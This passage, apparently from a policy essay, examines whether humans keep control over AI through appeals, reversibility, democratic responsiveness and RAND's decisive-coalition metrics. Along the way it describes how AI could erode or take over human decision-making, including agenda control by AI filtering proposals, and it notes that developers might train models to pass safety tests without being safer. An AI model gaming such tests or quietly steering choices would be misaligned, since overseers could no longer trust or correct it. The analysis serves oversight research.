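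At that scale, it matters most whether one successful appeal can correct every decision with the same fault. If a single bad rule caused 4,000 of the 10,000 errors, striking it down could raise the share corrected from 0.6% to about 40%. Software can make this easier because officials can often rerun every case, but the forum has to recognise the fault first.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

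Thousands of Dutch parents who were told to repay childcare benefits could object and go to court, but for years this did little to help most of them. The tax authority paid the benefits in advance and could later reclaim them. Under its "all or nothing" approach, parents who had missed a small payment or a document could lose a whole year's benefit and owe tens of thousands of euros.

From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning program to choose which applications to check. The program could give applicants without Dutch nationality a higher risk score. According to Amnesty International, officials reviewed the high-scoring applications by hand but received no explanation of the scores. The program helped decide whom to investigate, but the huge debts for small errors came from the law and the people applying it.

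| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | The authority stops paying benefits to hundreds of families who use the same childminding agency |
| March 2017 | One of its own lawyers advises that it has acted wrongly and should compensate families, but managers do not follow the advice |
| August 2017 | The National Ombudsman finds that the authority treated 232 families unfairly and recommends compensation, but cannot order it |
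| September 2018 | The newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL bring the scandal to wide public attention |
| October 2019 | The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, abandons the all-or-nothing approach |
| December 2020 | A parliamentary inquiry reports an "unprecedented injustice" |
| January 2021 | The government resigns |

By 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

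All four requirements failed in some way. The authority gave parents poor reasons and incomplete files, and some later received documents that officials had almost entirely blacked out. It also took far too long to answer objections. The Council of State upheld the harsh approach for years, although it had the power to help. The Ombudsman saw the injustice but couldn't end it.

The parents almost certainly noticed their debts, so the main problem was that their appeals rarely succeeded. If people win almost no appeals, the system corrects almost no errors, however many people notice and appeal. Appealing repeatedly helped little because the court applied the same interpretation each time.

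Pressure from several directions finally worked. The lawyer Eva González Pérez pursued the families' cases, the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept asking questions, and journalists published what they found. Pettit counts such pressure as editorial control and thinks campaign groups are probably more important to it than elected opponents. But the pressure took five years to change the court's approach, and by then many families had suffered lasting harm.

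### Rights to explanation and review in Europe

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. Companies may make such decisions if a contract requires them or the person explicitly consents, but the person can then demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. National or EU law can authorise other automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. People also have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind these decisions.

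Dutch officials reviewed the flagged applications by hand, so the tax authority could have argued that the decisions were not fully automated. The EU's Court of Justice made that argument harder to defend in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues warn that trade secrets can also stop regulators and courts from working out how a system reached a decision. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an understandable account of how a company used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests on both sides. The explanation may still be false, because the reasons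 in a model's output may not be the ones that produced its answer.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people seriously affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, even if a human takes the final step. These include systems for granting or reclaiming public benefits. The right was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone the main duties for these systems to December 2027, so it is uncertain how useful the right will be before then.

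The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a decision, but they must use other laws to get a new decision. Anyone may complain to a national authority that a company has broken the Act, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account. Neither law gives the public a general right to contest a company's decision to train a more capable model.

### AI-written submissions and AI help with appeals

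AI could swamp the channels for challenging decisions, as it could swamp public consultations. Fake comments were a problem even before ChatGPT. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake, and that one college student had submitted 7.7 million of them.

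In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) point out that people can show their commitment through the effort they put into taking part in politics. A letter shows that its author cares if it took an evening to write, but not if it took ten seconds. They also note that early fears that AI-generated content would bring down democracies had so far proved largely unfounded.

Appeals are easier to protect than consultations, because an office can match each appeal to a decision it has made. The greater danger is a rush of real people with weak cases. Suppose 900 of them join the 100 people with justified appeals in the earlier example, and the forum picks 100 cases at random. It would hear about ten justified appeals and correct six errors out of 1,000, or 0.6%. Filtering cases would help, but Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues observe that strict filters turn away genuine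 citizens and loose ones let too many submissions through. They recommend systems that let people prove they are human while keeping their privacy.

AI can also help people appeal when they would otherwise give up. If it raised the appeal rate from a fifth to three-fifths, the share of errors corrected would rise from 6% to 18%, provided the forum could hear every case. Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and Jiwoong Shin studied more than a million complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Complaints probably written with a language model were more likely to win relief from financial firms, and controlled experiments suggested that clearer, more persuasive writing was part of the reason. This is good evidence that AI helps people win, but weaker evidence that it helps correct errors, since better writing can also help someone with a bad case.

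### Changes that no single decision brings about

Being able to challenge individual decisions may not protect people from harm that builds up across many of them. In the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear, each company that replaces workers with AI may act lawfully and for good reasons. A court might review every one of these decisions and rightly uphold them all, yet people's influence would still decline. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues see a similar problem with opinions. If a newspaper publishes something false, its rivals can correct it in public, but when an AI model is biased across millions of private conversations, there is no shared place to contest that bias.

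People can sometimes contest a slow change with many causes by holding one institution responsible for the total effect. No single factory causes climate change, but the Dutch environmental group Urgenda sued its government for doing too little to cut the country's emissions. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut them by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The judges could rely on an agreed measure of emissions and on targets that governments had already endorsed. There is no comparable measure of human influence over the economy or the state, and no government has accepted a target for it.

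Rules made in advance can also turn a gradual change into a decision. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues propose thresholds at which extra safeguards automatically apply. For example, a court that went from using AI for research memos to using it for bail recommendations would have to tell the people affected, keep full records, require a human to sign off and provide a way to appeal. Such thresholds work only for changes that somebody foresaw.

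## Testing whether course can still be reversed

A successful challenge to a decision achieves little if nobody can undo its effects. This suggests another standard, by which humanity is in control of AI as long as it can still change course. This standard seems to require less than a shared goal. A supporter and an opponent of a halt to AI training want different things, but both could want to be able to reverse course in case they turn out to be wrong.

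Chin and colleagues defend a similar view. They think every complex system sometimes loses control of something, so it matters most whether people can recover. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that a collapse of civilisation could last for centuries and still be recoverable. Anyone who calls a loss reversible therefore has to specify what must return, how much of it and how soon, since a recovery after 300 years would not help the people who lived through the collapse.

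### The value of waiting

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that keeping a choice open can have a value of its own when a decision is irreversible. The French economist Claude Henry showed the same thing that year. Economists call this option value, or quasi-option value in environmental work.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that a country could clear for farming. The country can preserve the forest now and still clear it later, but once it clears the forest, it can no longer preserve it. If the country compares only the average benefits of clearing the forest with those of preserving it forever, it overlooks a third plan, which is to preserve the forest for now and decide when it knows more.

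Suppose a company could irreversibly release an AI model, for instance by publishing its weights, the learned numbers that let anyone run a copy. The release has a 60% chance of being worth +100 to the world and a 40% chance of being worth −100. Waiting a year loses 10 units of value.

| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 | 20 |
| Wait, find out for certain, release only on good news | 0.6 × 100 − 10 | 50 |
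| Wait, learn nothing, release anyway | 20 − 10 | 10 |
| Wait for a test that is right 80% of the time, and follow it | 0.48 × 100 − 0.08 × 100 − 10 | 30 |
| Release now in a form that the company can withdraw, limiting the loss to 20 | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 20 | 52 |

Waiting for certain news is worth 30 more than releasing at once, and it would be worthwhile as long as the delay itself lost less than 40. Waiting without learning anything loses 10, so a halt during which nobody studied the danger would have no option value. In the last row, the company does slightly better by releasing the model immediately than by waiting, because it can take the model back.

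Option value may not be the largest consideration in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but ordinary valuation questions, such as how much the forest benefits other countries, mattered considerably more. With AI, too, the result depends heavily on the size of the possible gains and losses, which people disagree about.

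### Collingridge's dilemma

In the example, the company can learn about the model before releasing it. But people often learn what a technology does only by using it widely. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is still easy to change, nobody knows what needs changing, and by the time the need is obvious, people depend on the technology and changing it is slow and expensive.

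Suppose a government lets AI decide benefit claims. Going back to human caseworkers would cost 5 in the first year, and the cost doubles every year as staff leave and other systems come to rely on the AI. The AI does harm worth 60, which becomes visible only in the fifth year. By then going back costs 80, so the government keeps a system it would never have chosen. If it had discovered the harm a year earlier, it could have gone back for 40.

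Chin and colleagues recommend that organisations give AI systems more responsibility in small steps, return to the previous step when a system does worse than what it replaced, and keep a fallback in case they have to remove it. This works well for faults that show up on a small scale, but less well for the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear. That loss would come from nearly everyone adopting AI, so no single trial would reveal it.

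Entrenchment does not always win, either, as the phase-out of CFCs showed, though affordable substitutes helped.

### Lock-in and four kinds of reversibility

Lock-in occurs when a past choice puts the alternatives out of reach. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on the environmental risks of AI, treats it as a stricter form of path dependence, the general tendency of earlier choices to constrain later ones. Expensive, long-lived infrastructure is one cause. *Why do we need social singularity?* adds that a technology often becomes locked in because people have spent money on it, have built routines around it or need to use what everyone else uses, rather than because it is better.

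Somebody might also make a course irreversible on purpose. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that a regime today can never be sure its supporters will stay loyal, whereas AI systems might hold the same values permanently. If one country or coalition became far more powerful than the rest of the world combined, it could set up a global government whose constitution lasted for an extremely long time.

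These causes affect different kinds of reversibility, and each kind needs its own check.

| Kind | What it requires | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | Somebody has the authority to order the change | Name the body and the law, and look for contracts or treaties that stand in the way |
| Technical | Operators can stop the system and do its work some other way | Switch it off for a week and see how staff cope |
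| Economic | Somebody can afford the change | Estimate the cost every year and see whether it is rising |
| Political | The people with the power to make the change would use it | List who would lose from it and whether they could block it |

A change of course needs all four. If each had an independent 90% chance of being present, the chance of having all of them would be about 66%. For example, a court could order a company to withdraw a model whose weights were public, but it could not recall the copies. An agency that had dismissed its caseworkers could switch off its AI in seconds, but would then have nobody to decide claims.

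### Why lost influence might not return

In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux of the US research institute RAND gives three reasons why people who lost their power to decide might never regain it. AI systems would be in control and would have to choose to give power back. People might no longer have the skills to take over. And AI would be part of so many decision-making structures that removing it would be very costly and complex.

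If every AI system obeys somebody, the first reason does not apply, though whoever gives the orders could also refuse to give up power. The other two reasons still apply.

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose that organisations regularly assess whether they could restore human decision-making. To pass, an organisation would need to keep the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and means of deliberation. An agency could run an unannounced drill in which human staff handle a sample of its AI's cases, and measure their speed and error rate. Such a drill would test technical reversibility well, but it could not show whether a government would be willing to pay for a permanent return to human decision-making.

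Chin and colleagues distinguish failures that die out from failures that spread. Suppose the AI system that runs a hospital fails and its patients go to neighbouring hospitals, which may become overloaded and fail too. If each failure causes 0.5 more on average, one initial failure leads to about two in total. If each causes 1.5 more, the fifth round alone adds more than seven. Having spare staff who can work without AI could be enough to make the failures die out.

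Attempts to regain control can also make matters worse. In one of Chin and colleagues' examples, a government finds that its AI border surveillance has become unreliable and sends a battle-ready force to replace it during repairs. The neighbouring country mistakes this for aggression, and armed conflict follows, even though engineers could have fixed the original fault.

### Evidence on lost skills

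The best-known evidence that AI erodes skills comes from colonoscopy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland, which compared examinations they did without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The share of examinations that found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. However, the study was not randomized. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and that the doctors did not find significantly fewer advanced growths.

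A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 29.7% of examinations before using AI, 31.5% while using it and 30.0% afterwards. For the experienced doctors, the results are consistent with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding such a polyp to a 12% rise, so a moderate loss of skill remains possible.

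Randomised experiments give clearer evidence of a short-term effect. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three of them, with 1,222 people. In the most careful one, some participants practised fractions with GPT-5 and others without it, and then everyone solved three problems alone. Those who had used AI solved 71%, compared with 77% for the others. People who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints, although participants chose how to use it. The whole session took about 15 minutes, so the experiment shows how quickly people come to rely on help, but not whether they lose a skill permanently.

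Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, argue that the loss could be close to permanent. In their model, H is a person's skill, from 0 to 1, and D is the share of tasks they hand to AI. Skill changes at the rate

α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

where α is the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting. Someone with almost no skill learns very slowly, because the first bracket is close to zero. Park and colleagues infer that recovery would take a time of around 100/α even if the AI disappeared. But that figure ignores the fact that each bit of regained skill speeds up the rest. Solving the equation with D set to zero gives a time of about 4.6/α to get from nothing to half of full skill. So in this model the main obstacle is getting people to stop delegating, and their skills can return if they do.

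One possible remedy is for people to do 20% of tasks without AI, which preserved 92% more skill than the baseline in the model's simulations. But if human work cost ten times as much as AI work, keeping a fifth of tasks for humans would cost 2.8 times as much in total as leaving everything to AI. A company or country whose rivals didn't do the same would be under pressure to stop.

Societies could lose shared knowledge as well as the skills of individuals. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a community whose shared knowledge depends on people's efforts to learn. Good AI advice helps each person but gives them less reason to learn. According to the MIT Stone Center, this can create a tipping point below which the community may be unable to sustain its knowledge. Nobody has yet measured where that point would lie.

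Many lost skills don't matter. Few people can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but Chin and colleagues observe that matches have made people better at lighting fires. For reversibility, the skills worth protecting are those people would need to notice that an AI system was failing and to do without it while replacing it.

### AI systems that people have withdrawn

Organisations sometimes change course. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 automated decision systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had cancelled or paused. Because the researchers set out to find cancelled systems, their findings can't show what share of failing systems stay in use.

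Businesses have reversed course too. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents and resolving routine queries in under two minutes, compared with 11 minutes for people. Klarna cut back on hiring, but service got worse, especially in unusual cases. Its chief executive admitted that the cost-cutting had gone too far, and the company started hiring people again.

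Klarna could do this because plenty of people still knew how to answer customers' questions. If every company had made the same change 20 years earlier, there might have been nobody to hire. Withdrawing a system also does not undo its effects. After Australia's government abandoned Robodebt, an automated scheme that had wrongly claimed debts from welfare recipients, it refunded hundreds of millions of dollars, but the recipients had already spent years under threat. In all of these cases, one organisation or government could make the change on its own.

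### Reversal as a collective decision

Changing humanity's course would usually take many decision-makers, so the standard may bring back the need for agreement that it seemed to avoid. People can agree to keep their options open without agreeing on a goal, but to use an option they have to agree that something has gone wrong and agree on what to do instead.

Suppose ten powers can train leading AI models, and after some bad news each independently has an 80% chance of agreeing to stop.

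| Powers that must agree | Chance of stopping |
|---|---|
| All ten | 11% |
| At least nine | 38% |
| At least eight | 68% |
| At least seven | 88% |

The world can probably change course if seven of the ten powers are enough, but probably not if all ten must agree, even though each is likely to want to. The number needed depends on the technology as well as on the voting rule. Seven powers might be enough if they controlled the supply of chips, but not if any of the other three could cause a catastrophe alone.

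Independence is a strong assumption, since a disaster that everyone could see might persuade all ten at once. In the extreme case where they always made the same choice, the chance of stopping would be 80% under any of these rules. Clear shared evidence therefore helps most when the decision has to be unanimous.

By the same arithmetic, a halt is much easier to reverse than a race. If a halt lasts only while all ten powers observe it, and each has an independent 20% chance of leaving, there is an 89% chance that at least one will leave and end it. The value of keeping options open is therefore usually a reason to favor the halt, unless the halt itself closes off something important.

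Humanity, and not just a few rulers, would have the option to reverse course only if people in general also had some way to make those in charge use it.

### Triggers and expiry dates

People can avoid having to reach agreement in a crisis by reaching it beforehand. A trigger is a rule that takes effect when something measurable happens, without a further vote. An expiry date ends a permission or a law unless people renew it. Both change what happens when people can't agree. If permission to train AI models lasted until ten powers all agreed to end it, and each was 80% likely to agree, as before, the chance of stopping would be 11%. If permission expired every year unless all ten renewed it, and each was 80% likely to do so, the chance of stopping would be 89%.

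The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a trigger of this kind. If a party to the agreement complained that Iran was not complying, United Nations sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. No country could protect Iran with a veto, because vetoing that resolution would let the sanctions return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. But Russia and China rejected the move as invalid, so the trigger could not ensure that every country would apply the sanctions.

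Expiry dates can turn into a formality. They give opponents of a measure a regular opportunity to end it, but the opponents still need enough votes. The US Congress put an expiry date on some of the surveillance powers it created after the September 2001 attacks, then renewed them repeatedly until several lapsed in 2020.

For AI, the hard part is choosing what to measure. Suppose one new model in 20 is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 45 of the 50 dangerous ones and 95 of the 950 safe ones, so about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. That many false alarms would be tolerable if each led to a short pause for further tests, but much less so if each led to a permanent ban. Companies might also learn to train models that pass the test without being any safer.

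### When keeping options open is a mistake

Delay can also do irreversible damage. The OECD's example is climate change, where waiting for better science avoids spending that governments could not recover but allows more warming that they could not undo. Halting AI training could likewise prevent some irreversible harms and cause others. If a more capable model would have led to a cure, people who died of the disease during the halt would have lost their chance at it. In the earlier example, waiting stops being worthwhile once it costs more than 40, and nobody knows whether the losses from a halt would be above or below the equivalent figure.

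Some lasting changes are good. Few people regret that the eradication of smallpox is hard to reverse. Constitutions protect basic rights from ordinary majorities so that a brief shift in public opinion cannot remove them, and countries would have little reason to rely on a treaty that any of them could abandon overnight.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that advanced AI might let people make strongly binding commitments that last indefinitely. This could help countries that, as Assadi notes, cannot easily bind themselves to agreements. But it could also let a country commit irrevocably to retaliating against an attack with weapons of mass destruction, even if retaliation would hurt that country. A false alarm could then start a war that nobody could call off.

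Some agreements let members withdraw, but only under certain conditions. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but requires three months' notice. Countries that joined a halt could agree on a longer notice period and let inspectors stay until it ended, which would give the other members time to respond before the departing country began a new training run.

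## Testing democratic responsiveness and measuring who decides

A treaty that governments can leave gives ordinary people some control only if their wishes affect whether governments leave it. Responsiveness is how much outcomes change when the people's wishes change. Testing it requires asking what would have happened if people had wanted something else.

If two governments halt AI training and most people in both countries want a halt, the match between policy and opinion could still be a coincidence, as in the earlier case of the three leaders who halted training without consulting anyone.

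| Government | If most people want a halt | If most people want to race |
|---|---|---|
| Follows public opinion | Halt | Race |
| Fears a rival's AI and ignores public opinion | Halt | Halt |

A pollster would find that policy matches opinion in both countries, but only the first government is responsive.

Those in power can also shape the opinion that policy follows. Suppose 40% of people want to race, and an AI company spends a year promoting racing through its chatbot. Support rises to 60%, and the government then lets companies race. The government responded to opinion, but the company effectively chose the outcome. Persuasion is a normal part of politics, and scientists and campaigners do it too. It undermines responsiveness when one side controls what people hear, so a full test also has to estimate what people would have wanted without that control.

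### Whose wishes change American policy

Researchers study how public opinion affects policy by comparing many decisions, because they can't rerun history with different public opinion. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a particular change in national policy. For each change, they estimated support among people on middle incomes and among the affluent (people at the 90th percentile of income), recorded the positions of powerful interest groups, and checked whether the government made the change within four years.

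Gilens and Page found that the wishes of people on middle incomes predicted policy when considered alone, but made almost no difference after accounting for the wishes of affluent people and interest groups. The government adopted roughly 30% of changes whether few or most people on middle incomes wanted them. It adopted about 18% of the changes that one in five affluent people favoured, and about 45% of those that four in five favoured.

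Critics pointed out that affluent and middle-income people usually wanted the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and people on middle incomes 47%. Gilens and Page's model also explains only about 7% of the variation in outcomes, and Omar Bashir used simulations to argue that their method can seriously underestimate the influence of people on middle incomes.

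Gilens and Page had anticipated part of this criticism. People on middle incomes may often get the policies they want without influencing them, because the affluent want the same policies. But if the affluent decided everything, they should have won much more than 53% of the time when the groups disagreed. The affluent probably have more influence, though the evidence doesn't show that everyone else has none. These figures cover only changes that pollsters asked about, so they provide little evidence about who decides which proposals are considered.

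### The public as a thermostat

Christopher Wlezien, one of those critics, had proposed another way to study responsiveness in *The Public as Thermostat* (1995). Polls usually ask whether people want more or less of something. In his model, the answer depends on the gap between the policy people want and the policy they have:

demand for more = preferred level − current level

Suppose people want AI rules with a strictness of 70 on some scale, and the current rules are at 40, so demand for stricter rules is 30. If the government closes half the gap each year, the rules rise to 55 and then 62.5, and demand falls to 15 and then 7.5. If the government does nothing, demand stays at 30. So in a responsive system, demand for stricter rules should fall as the rules approach what people want.

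Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on defence and several social programmes, where fewer people wanted further increases after spending rose. With Stuart Soroka, he later found that budgets in the United States, Britain and Canada also tended to follow public demand, more closely on some issues than others. The model depends on people noticing what their government does, because people who want an AI law will keep asking for one if they don't know it has passed.

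### American AI policy in late 2026

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of American adults held that view in September 2026, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans agreeing. Only 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In February, 63% were worried about its speed, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The two polls gave respondents different answer options, so comparing them can't show a small change. On Wlezien's model, steady demand for a slowdown suggests that policy has not satisfied it. But AI also advanced during those months, so the rules could have become stricter and still fallen further behind the technology.

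Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. President Trump opposed a slowdown, and 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. But they had no obvious alternative, because 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI.

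Congress had done little about it. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to the headline of Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. One prominent bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits and incident reports from the largest developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A Senate draft would let the government block unsafe models but would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

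The November elections gave people a more direct say on data centres. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures in ten states went against the industry. A binding measure easily passes the test of responsiveness, because the result would have been different if most voters had wanted something else. But the measures concerned what companies may build locally, and a company can build elsewhere and train the same model.

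Responsiveness in Congress is harder to judge. Democrats won both houses, and Gage cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly attributes the Democrats' success to anxiety about AI. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races, but expects the result to make strong AI legislation much more likely.

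If Hashim is right, Americans might have elected the same Congress even if they had wanted AI to develop faster. A strict law would then depend on how people voted but not on what they wanted from AI. The exit poll does not refute this, since someone can call AI a major factor even if they would have voted the same way without it. But members of Congress may respond to polls between elections, which would make AI policy responsive to public opinion even if no one's vote had depended on AI.

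Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, reads the result as a mandate, though as a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act she has an interest in doing so. She is revising the bill to let the government pause models whose developers fail to control catastrophic risks. She also notes that in 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. California, New York and Illinois have since kept or passed their own laws on advanced AI, which gives the public another route when Congress does not act.

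The president can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The morning after the election, Hashim expected the Democrats to end up with as many as 56 senators and 261 representatives. On those figures, at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives would have to join every Democrat. The new Congress meets in January 2027, so nobody yet knows whether federal law will follow public opinion.

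### RAND's measures of who decides

Comparing polls with laws shows whether outcomes follow opinion, but not whose agreement was necessary. Moon and Boudreaux try to measure that using decisive coalitions, a concept also used in the proof of Arrow's theorem. They want to track how many humans belong to such coalitions as AI takes over more decisions. A decisive coalition is minimal if removing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

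Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics: how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. These could be applied, for example, to a five-member board that decides by majority vote, before and after two human members give up their seats to AI systems.

| | Five humans | Three humans and two AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive coalitions | 16 | 16 |
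| Size of each minimal coalition | 3 | 3 |
| Minimal coalitions | 10 | 10 |
| Those with three humans | 10 | 1 |
| Those with two humans and one AI | 0 | 6 |
| Those with one human and two AIs | 0 | 3 |
| Average number of humans in a minimal coalition | 3 | 1.8 |

There are 16 decisive coalitions: ten with three members, five with four, and one with all five. The number and size of the coalitions stay the same when the AI systems join, so the change is visible only in who their members are. The three humans can still outvote both AI systems, but only if they all agree.

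These figures may understate the change, because they are calculated as if every member voted independently. If both AI systems run on the same model and always vote alike, a human who disagrees with them can win only if both other humans agree. If every independent vote is equally likely to go either way, each member of the original board decides the result 37.5% of the time, which is how often the other four split evenly. On the new board, a human's vote decides it only 25% of the time, while the pair of AI systems decides it 75% of the time. This calculation comes closer to measuring responsiveness, because it shows how often the outcome would change if a member wanted something different.

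If a third seat passed to the same model, the three AI systems would win every vote. There would still formally be ten minimal coalitions, nine of them including a human, but no human's vote could change the outcome.

#### Three routes to losing influence

Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI can reduce human influence. Human disenfranchisement means that fewer humans take part in decisions, as when a board automates the work of two members and abolishes their seats. AI enfranchisement means that AI systems gain a say, as they did on the five-member board. Agenda control means that AI systems shape which options humans get to consider.

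Agenda control is the hardest to detect. Suppose all five board members are human, but an AI system reads 100 proposals and forwards only three to the board. The members can vote freely on those three, and every coalition count looks the same as before. But the other 97 cannot be adopted, even if all five members would have preferred one of them. Boudreaux told RAND that the effect would be "practically invisible", because people would not know what the system had left out. The board could check by having a person read a random sample of the rejected proposals.

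He also suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision each system handles. If officials used to reject 20 recommendations in 100 and now reject two, the system may have improved or the officials may have stopped checking. An auditor could find out which by adding some deliberately bad recommendations and counting how many the officials catch.

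In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. If that coalition is one AI system, humans have lost their say. But taken literally, the description also fits a board of five humans that acts only when all five agree, because the whole board is its only minimal coalition. So the number of minimal coalitions is a poor warning sign unless we also know who belongs to them.

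Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions. If the mixed board needed at least two human votes for any decision, the two AI systems could no longer win with the support of only one human, and seven of the ten minimal coalitions would remain. This rule would not help against agenda control, and people could satisfy it by routinely approving whatever the AI systems proposed.

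### Who decides at Anthropic

The same counts can describe a real company such as Anthropic, which set out its voting structure in October 2026 when it filed to sell shares to the public. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees are not allowed to hold the company's stock directly. On almost all other shareholder matters, one share that the seven co-founders hold through a company carries 50.1% of the vote.

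| Decision | Who can settle it | Part played by public shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Electing most of the board | The trust | None |
| Most other shareholder votes, by simple majority | The founders' holding company | They can vote but cannot change the result |

In those other votes, the holding company is a minimal coalition of one. All the other shares together carry 49.9% of the vote but can never change the result. If the seven founders settle their position by majority vote, any four of them can decide it, so there are 35 possible minimal coalitions of people. This is close to the model's end state, except that the holding company does not elect most of the board.

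Every member of these coalitions is human, so a metric that checks only for AI members would detect no problem. It can detect a loss of final human power, but not whether the wider public has a say. One reason for the arrangement is that trustees without a direct stake in the company may find it easier to choose directors who would halt a profitable but dangerous project, though these trustees still don't answer to the public.

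The vote counts also leave out pressure from customers who can leave, engineers who can resign, and governments that can change the law. A director may depend on AI-written briefings, which no vote count would show. The founders' control also has a condition: it ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

### Letting the public shape a model

Developers could instead give the public a say in how they build AI. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran an early attempt called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot. Researchers turned those with broad support into a constitution, a written set of principles for training a model. Roughly half of its ideas overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written itself.

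The researchers then trained one model on each constitution, which is close to a direct test of whether public input changes a model. The model trained on the publicly written constitution showed less social bias on a standard test, and the two models did about equally well at language and mathematics. Public input therefore made a measurable difference, but Anthropic did not have to use the result in its products. It later added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

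The experiment covered only one of many decisions in building a model. Bachmann and colleagues identify others, including these five.

| Decision | What people might have views on |
|---|---|
| Whether to authorise the system | Harm to people who never use it |
| Which data to collect | Whose writing or images go into it |
| How to label the data | Whose judgment counts when annotators disagree |
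| Which design to use | Energy use, and how easily people can explain its outputs |
| What to train it to do | How to trade off accuracy, safety, fairness and cost |

Most people could not choose between technical designs, but they may care about the consequences. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that public-interest groups or regulators with the right expertise could represent them. They also propose analysing a finished AI system as if it were a voting rule. Researchers could then vary people's preferences and see whether the system's behaviour changes. The paper does not test any particular way of consulting people.

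A company could decide alone whether to authorise training the model while consulting the public about everything else. The authorisation decision matters most to someone who wants a halt.

### AI agents as representatives

Few people have time to take part in so many decisions. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could take part on their behalf. An agent interviews a person about a policy, then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. After each agent has spoken, another AI system revises a draft policy.

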